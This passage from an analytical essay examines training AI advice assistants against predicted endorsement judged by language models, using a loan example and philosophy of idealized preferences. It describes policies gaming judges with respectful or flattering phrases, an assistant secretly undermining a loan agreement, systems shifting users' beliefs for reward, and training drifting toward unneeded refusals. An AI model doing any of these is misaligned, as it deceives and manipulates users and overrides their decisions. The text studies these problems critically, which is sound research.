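If judges have different biases, the same trick is less likely to earn a policy high scores from all of them. Suppose each of three judges wrongly favors the respectful version of a poor answer 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will favor it only 0.8 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistake, the figure stays at 20 percent, and the two extra judges add expense without reducing errors.

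Real judges fall in between. The five judges in *Judging the Judges* differed enough in their preference for length that combining them should reduce that bias. But the two judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used in training made the same kinds of mistakes, and the models used to predict ChangeMyView posters agreed with one another more than with the posters.

*Co-RL* (Li, 2026) reports better results when different models reward one another during training. Using models of different families and sizes, and rewording their training questions, reduced their shared errors and helped prevent training from collapsing. The models had no correct answers to learn from, yet their average scores on seven text benchmarks rose by 3.0 to 8.6 percent. Those were reasoning tasks, where a model has some chance of working out the right answer, but models that know nothing about a lender can't work out the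 lender's future feelings in the same way.

A stronger single judge may help more. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, overall quality declined less than half as much with the stronger judge as with the weaker one on medical questions, and about a fifth as much on science questions. Better criteria are still needed, because quality declined even with the stronger judge.

### Removing or penalizing the phrases

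A developer could have another model rewrite every answer in the same plain style before the judge reads it. This would remove the respectful phrase, leaving only the first column of the two-by-two table, where good advice leads by 0.20. The rewriting model would have to keep everything that matters. For example, "I haven't seen the accounts, so treat this as a rough guide" looks like an empty hedge but contains a useful fact. The judge would also stop influencing tone, so the developer would need another reward to discourage rudeness or flattery.

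A simpler remedy is to subtract points for the phrase. Subtracting its average gain of 0.20 would change the invented scores as follows.

| | Without the phrase | With the phrase, after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Poor advice | 0.35 | 0.40 |

Good advice now beats poor advice in every comparison. But a policy giving poor advice still gains 0.05 by using the phrase, because the phrase had raised the score of poor advice by more than the average increase. The penalty also works only for phrases the developer's detector recognizes. If the detector looks for "you know best", the policy may learn to write "nobody understands this better than you".

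*Reward Bias Substitution* describes a broader version of this problem. When a reward model relies on several surface features, correcting one can shift training toward the others. For instance, a length penalty could encourage answers that are shorter but more flattering or confident. Penalizing all long answers can also remove useful information.

Corrections can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined several reward models whose developers had already trained them not to favor longer answers, and found signs of slight overcorrection. An adjustment based on the models' internal activity changed the scores by less than 10 percent for shorter answers and, in one model, by up to 20 percent for long ones.

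Even a standard remedy, such as showing the judge both answers in both orders, needs testing. In *Judging the Judges*, this remedy raised one judge's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on an ordinary test, but lowered three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points on a test with deliberately misleading answers. After any correction, a developer should therefore repeat the whole two-by-two test with new phrases, rather than only check that the old phrase no longer affects the judgments.

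Another approach is to make the reward less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes removing a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step, so that no single criterion counts every time. Removing 30 to 50 percent worked best, because it kept the training reward close to its usual level and made the reward harder for the policy to exploit. An endorsement judge could use a different selection of questions at each step, such as whether the lender would endorse the answer after a week and whether the answer asks for information the decision depends on. This won't help if the same phrase raises the score on every question.

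*RubricArmor* instead improves the criteria by testing them against answers designed to exploit them. For personal advice, the most useful test answers would be poor advice that includes a respectful phrase. A developer could add such answers to the reward model's training data, pair each with good advice in plain wording, and label the good advice as better.

### Checking the policy against people

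All these remedies depend on the developer noticing that the reward no longer tracks the quality of the advice, and the developer can't see this from the reward alone. With the weaker judge in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training reward kept rising almost to the end. But on HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, the policy scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

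The equivalent check for an endorsement reward is to save copies of the policy during training, show their answers to people, and collect ratings both immediately and after the reflection condition. Immediate ratings alone are not enough, as the RLHS study showed. If the judge's scores rise from one copy to the next while people's ratings after reflection fall, the developer should go back to the earlier copy.

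A developer would need about 390 people for each copy to run such a check. That many gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 percent in the share who still endorse the advice, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Training may end before the ratings arrive, so the developer should wait for them before releasing the policy.

In the meantime, a measure that needs no additional judge could help a developer decide which copies to test. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely the policy was to produce an answer with and without the rubric in its prompt. The difference closely tracked the panel's scores throughout training and indicated the best stopping point to within 100 steps. A developer could try the same comparison with the reflection question in place of the rubric. It would measure only how well the policy had absorbed the question, so people who had taken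 the week to think would still have to do the final check.

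## Whose reflection should be predicted, and when may it overrule what the person says?

Even if a developer removes the judge's biases and the judge correctly predicts what the lender would say after a week of thought, the lender may say something different today. The developer still has to justify training an assistant on the prediction instead of on the lender's own words. That is difficult if the lender could reach several conclusions, never agreed to follow a prediction, or would endorse the advice later only because the advice had changed them.

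### Why philosophers look past what people want now

Philosophers have long debated whether a person's good depends on what they want or on what they would want if they knew more. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, and someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. Full-information accounts handle such cases by basing a person's good on what they would want if fully informed.

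Information can also change people so much that their new desires no longer suit their old lives. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of a laborer whose fully informed self has learned to enjoy proving theorems. That self's wish to work on a hard mathematical problem has little to do with what would be good for the laborer. To avoid this kind of problem, the philosopher Peter Railton proposed asking what the informed self would want the actual person to want, in that person's own situation.

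In the loan example, the lender's informed self has already read the brother's accounts, so doesn't want to see them, but would want the lender to ask for them. The sample endorsement prompt makes a similar adjustment by asking which answer the lender would endorse "as advice for the day they asked".

### One lender, several considered views

The forum post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* summarizes several objections that Sobel raised to full-information accounts in 1994. One is that they produce "too many voices". A person's informed view would keep changing, so each person has many informed selves, some of whom would give conflicting advice. Picking one moment seems arbitrary, and combining the selves requires a rule for settling their disagreements.

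The order in which someone learns things can have the same effect. Suppose the lender first hears their partner say that the household can live on one salary, then reads the accounts, notices the confirmed catering orders, and decides to lend. If they read the accounts first, they might notice a large bank debt, and their partner's reassurance might then sound like wishful thinking. The lender learns the same facts both times. Asking them which order was better may not help, because after either one they could reasonably believe it had led them to the right decision.

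The result of reflection also depends on how information is presented. The philosopher Richard Brandt wanted people to confront their desires with relevant information repeatedly and vividly. But vividly imagining the brother's disappointment favors answer A, while vividly imagining an empty bank account favors answer B. Velleman (1988) also criticizes full-information accounts in *Brandt's Definition of Good*.

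Philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that one advisor could fairly compare very different lives. Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's work that choosing licorice over peach ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness" changes what the person can appreciate. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives might have no personality left to base a preference on.

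Norlin replies that Rosati's argument applies only to accounts that require a person to know everything about their options. An account based on what the person is capable of knowing might not be vulnerable to it. An endorsement judge can assume even less, since its prompt can limit the question to one decision, a few facts and a week of reflection. Making a loan, for example, usually won't turn the lender into a different kind of person. Rosati's argument is stronger when someone asks whether to have a child or enter a monastery, and a developer should give predicted endorsement less weight in those cases.

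A judge can also be useful without being perfect. In the forum post *Against Utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument and finds that it depends on the judge never making a mistake, a standard no moral system could meet. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* similarly argues that a definition of what is good for someone has to work in every case, but a method for finding it out can be approximate. It suggests simulating many possible versions of a person and having them vote and bargain, as in a parliament.

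A simple version of this would run the endorsement judge under several reflection conditions. In an invented example, two lenders ask the same question, and the judge gives these probabilities that each would endorse answer A.

| Reflection condition | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| A week of thought | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Accounts first, then a talk with the partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| A talk with the partner first, then the accounts | 0.35 | 0.60 |
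| The accounts alone | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Both averages imply the same reward gap of −0.62, but only the first lender's considered view is fairly stable. A developer could train only on pairs where every condition favors the same answer, but someone still has to choose the conditions. If three of the four had involved a partner who supports the loan, the average might have favored A.

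Sobel's later reply to David Enoch suggests how to choose. Enoch had asked why anyone who grounds a person's good in their desires should improve those desires first. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, but if the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong. Sobel answers that informed desires deserve more authority because they rest on an accurate idea of what an option would be like. People cleanse their palates between flavors at a careful ice cream tasting for the same reason.

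By this standard, seeing the accounts is a good reflection condition because the lender learns more about what they are choosing. A week of thought is good if it reminds them that these savings are all they have to fall back on, but if it only makes them gloomier, their new view should carry no more weight than their old one.

### Shaping an answer or refusing a request

Even if every condition favors the same answer, the lender has not agreed to anything. Acting on a prediction of what they would endorse can be paternalistic, meaning it replaces their own judgment of what is good for them with someone else's.

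How serious this is depends on what the assistant does. Suppose the lender writes back the next day, "I've decided to lend him the money. Please draft a loan agreement." An endorsement judge correctly predicts that 80 percent of such lenders will regret the loan.

| What the assistant could do | What happens to the lender's decision |
|---|---|
| Draft the agreement | The lender carries it out as planned |
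| Draft it and ask once what they could afford to lose | The lender can reconsider or ignore the question |
| Add a repayment schedule and explain why | The lender can keep the schedule or delete it |
| Secretly include terms the brother will probably reject | The assistant undermines it without telling them |
| Refuse to draft the agreement | The lender has to find help elsewhere |

The third row is a reasonable limit. In the first three rows, the prediction affects how the assistant helps, but the lender can see what the assistant has done and make the final decision. The fourth response is worse than an open refusal because the lender may never learn why the loan fell through.

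The harm from a mistake also favors asking an extra question over refusing. Out of 1,000 such lenders, 200 would still be glad they had lent the money. An extra question takes each of them a few seconds, but a refusal denies them help with a decision that was theirs to make.

Shemmer argues that advice from an informed self must be justifiable, at least in principle, to the person or to someone they have good reason to trust. Otherwise it "loses its status as advice and becomes an imposition". In Shemmer's example, a person's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and wants the actual person to convert too. That wish may be sincere and well informed, but it gives the person no reason to convert.

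Answer B passes this test because the lender can see why the amount they can afford to lose matters. "You will probably regret this" does not pass, even if the prediction is accurate, unless the assistant also gives the reason behind it. For example, it could say that people who lend their only savings often wish they had kept some back.

The lender might also say they don't care what they would think next week. Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with something they care about, and Norlin compares ignoring an informed self to a chocolate-hater ignoring the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's motivations include their ideals. If the lender has said they want to become more careful with money, a reminder appeals to something they already value.

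Training won't by itself preserve the distinction between shaping how a request is carried out and refusing it. If the policy writes one answer that drafts the loan agreement and another that refuses, and the judge predicts that most lenders would later be grateful for the refusal, training will make refusals more common. To prevent this, a developer could use endorsement scores only to compare answers that carry out the request. Any refusal would then need a separate justification, such as the risk of serious harm to someone else.

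People can also authorize an assistant to hold them to a decision. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it is acting on something Alice actually said rather than on a prediction of what she would endorse. But Alice gave the second instruction too, so the assistant could remind her of the first one and ask whether she still wants to cancel it.

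### When the advice changes the person

In a second version of Alice's story, developers have trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging healthy habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied. By the end, she endorses what the assistant did, though the original Alice might have been horrified.

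Carroll and colleagues analyze such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the possible situations and actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a fixed reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change this state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. The value of an action can therefore depend on which version of the person judges it.

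In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The original Bob values each exposure at −100, but exposure turns him into a believer who values every exposure at +100. The table applies these values to three exposures in a row, assuming doing nothing is worth zero.

| Which Bob judges the three exposures | Total reward |
|---|---|
| The original Bob judges all three | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
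| Bob judges each one as it happens | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| The final Bob judges all three | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |

Carroll and colleagues show that ratings collected at the time give the system an incentive to convert Bob if there are more than two steps. A delayed rating of the whole experience strengthens this incentive, because the converted Bob now approves even of the first exposure. His final rating is sincere, and an endorsement judge could predict it perfectly. Waiting for real people to give their considered views corrects a judge's mistaken predictions, but it doesn't remove the incentive to influence those people.

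The same could happen with the loan. If the assistant spends a year telling the lender that generous people don't count money, the lender may lose everything and still endorse answer A. Smaller effects of this kind have already appeared in studies of flattering chats (Cheng and colleagues) and policy chats (Hewitt and colleagues).

Letting the original person judge everything can lock in their existing views. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when a developer records his preferences, the policy that best satisfies those preferences is to keep showing him more. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

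Influence can also be good. If Bob's story were about learning to enjoy classical music, the same numbers might result from good teaching. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a formal model may not be able to distinguish welcome from unwelcome influence. They compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person should count. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so restrictive that in many settings the AI could only do nothing. But they remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

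It is also not enough to ask whether someone would later approve of a change. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that a heroin addict may think heroin is an excellent idea, but the strength of that later desire is no reason to give anyone heroin. The commenter would rather use people's current values to judge their possible future experiences, including the experience of having new desires fulfilled.

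A developer can at least measure how much the advice affects later endorsement. In a hypothetical experiment, the developer randomly gives answer A to 100 lenders and answer B to another 100. A month later, all the lenders read both answers and say which they endorse. In each group, 70 percent choose the answer they received. If the developer had asked lenders only about the answer they received, A and B would have looked equally good. Asking about both shows that 70 percent of the lenders who received A endorse it, compared with 30 percent of those who received B.

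The 40-point difference comes from the advice and from what happened after people acted on it. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since people can learn from taking out a loan just as they can from tasting pineapple. The developer could next tell everyone the real failure rate of restaurants and ask again. If the difference fell to 10 points, most of it probably depended on missing or false information.

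The prompt for an endorsement judge could specify that the lender thinks for a week before reading either answer. This keeps the answers from influencing the reflection used to judge them, but it can't undo the influence of earlier conversations with the same assistant.

### Following what people say

Instead of predicting endorsement, a developer could have the assistant follow people's expressed wishes. The lender knows things that no judge can see, such as what their brother did for them ten years ago, and they will have to live with the result. They can also correct the assistant immediately if it misunderstands them, whereas they can't correct a prediction about next week that they never see.

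An assistant can defer to what people say without exploiting their mistakes. If someone asks for the glass on the table, thinking it contains water, a good assistant tells them it contains bleach. They can then ask for something else, and nobody has to guess what they would want on reflection.

The main problem with expressed wishes arises when developers use them as a training reward. Rewarding immediate approval encourages flattery, as the GPT-4o update showed, and can also encourage an assistant to influence what people want. Carroll and colleagues find the same incentive in recommendation systems trained on clicks, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment, after seeing what the system has shown them. Following a request is therefore different from training an assistant to produce satisfied requests, since the training can reward it for changing what people ask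 for.

### Letting people do the reflecting

A second alternative is to have people reflect and then rate the answers themselves. In the reflective conversations that Blair and colleagues tested, the person decides when the model's account of their values is stable, so they have some control over when the reflection is finished. They would not have that control if a model were only prompted to imagine them reflecting for a week.

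A lender who actually reflects might also surprise the developer by rejecting both answers, saying that the money matters less than being repaid on time, or mentioning a sister whom neither answer considered. An endorsement judge that chooses between answers 1 and 2 can't reveal any of this, and nobody can tell whether its choice is right without asking people like the lender.

If each of 10,000 training comparisons needed a 16-minute conversation like theirs, people would spend nearly 2,700 hours talking. Checking 1 percent of the judge's predictions with conversations, as in Christiano's scheme, would take about 27 hours, not counting any delay for further thought. People willing to take part may also be more patient than most users.

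The conversation can influence people too, because the model suggests things to consider. A developer could vary the wording of the conversation from person to person, or have some people reflect alone, and see whether their conclusions differ. If they do, the ratings depend partly on the method of reflection, just as the judge's predictions depend on its prompt.

### Standards that no prediction can override

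Kazeev and Phan would rather hold AI to standards that don't depend on what anyone wants. Their goal for training is competence, meaning how well the assistant solves the person's actual problem. The assistant must also stay accurate, honest and lawful, even if doing otherwise would produce a better result.

In an invented example, an honest answer about the loan has a predicted endorsement of 0.6. Another answer, which exaggerates how often restaurants fail, scores 0.8 because most lenders would be grateful to have kept their money. A penalty of 0.1 for lying would reduce its score to 0.7, so training would still favor the lie, whereas a fixed limit would exclude it whatever its score.

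The developer can check these standards without asking what the lender would endorse. It can use restaurant records to check whether nine in ten family-funded restaurants succeed. For honesty, Kazeev and Phan propose testing whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities when someone rewords the question. They also let an assistant choose its framing, its emphasis and when to introduce each fact, as an honest doctor would. An assistant could mention the risk before the brother's good qualities, but it couldn't invent a risk.

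Fixed standards also give a clearer reason to refuse. If the lender asks for false accounts to reassure their partner, the assistant should decline because producing them would be fabricating evidence, not because it predicts the lender would regret it.

One objection is that the standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness reflect a particular culture, since they can look like modern Western values. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defense belongs to a tradition, but reply that each standard can be tested against something outside people's preferences, such as the facts or the model's own beliefs. They also concede that enforcement can't be absolute in practice. For instance, an assistant may write a persuasive sales pitch but not a fake testimonial.

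The larger problem is that the standards leave many personal questions open. Without the false statistic, answer A can be as accurate, honest and lawful as B, and the two differ mainly in how much weight they give to loyalty and security. Kazeev and Phan treat such differences as legitimate tradeoffs and say an assistant should adapt to the person when handling them. They also recommend research into predicting what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. An endorsement judge could therefore rank the answers that meet the fixed standards.

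Changing preferences can still be a problem within those limits. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers someone for whom being married and being unmarried are equally worthwhile, so their preference has to break the tie. If that preference depends on which life they choose, it gives them no stable standard for choosing. Similarly, a lender might come to value loyalty more after making the loan and security more after refusing it. The lender would then endorse either choice afterward, and a judge that favored one would be making the lender's decision for them.
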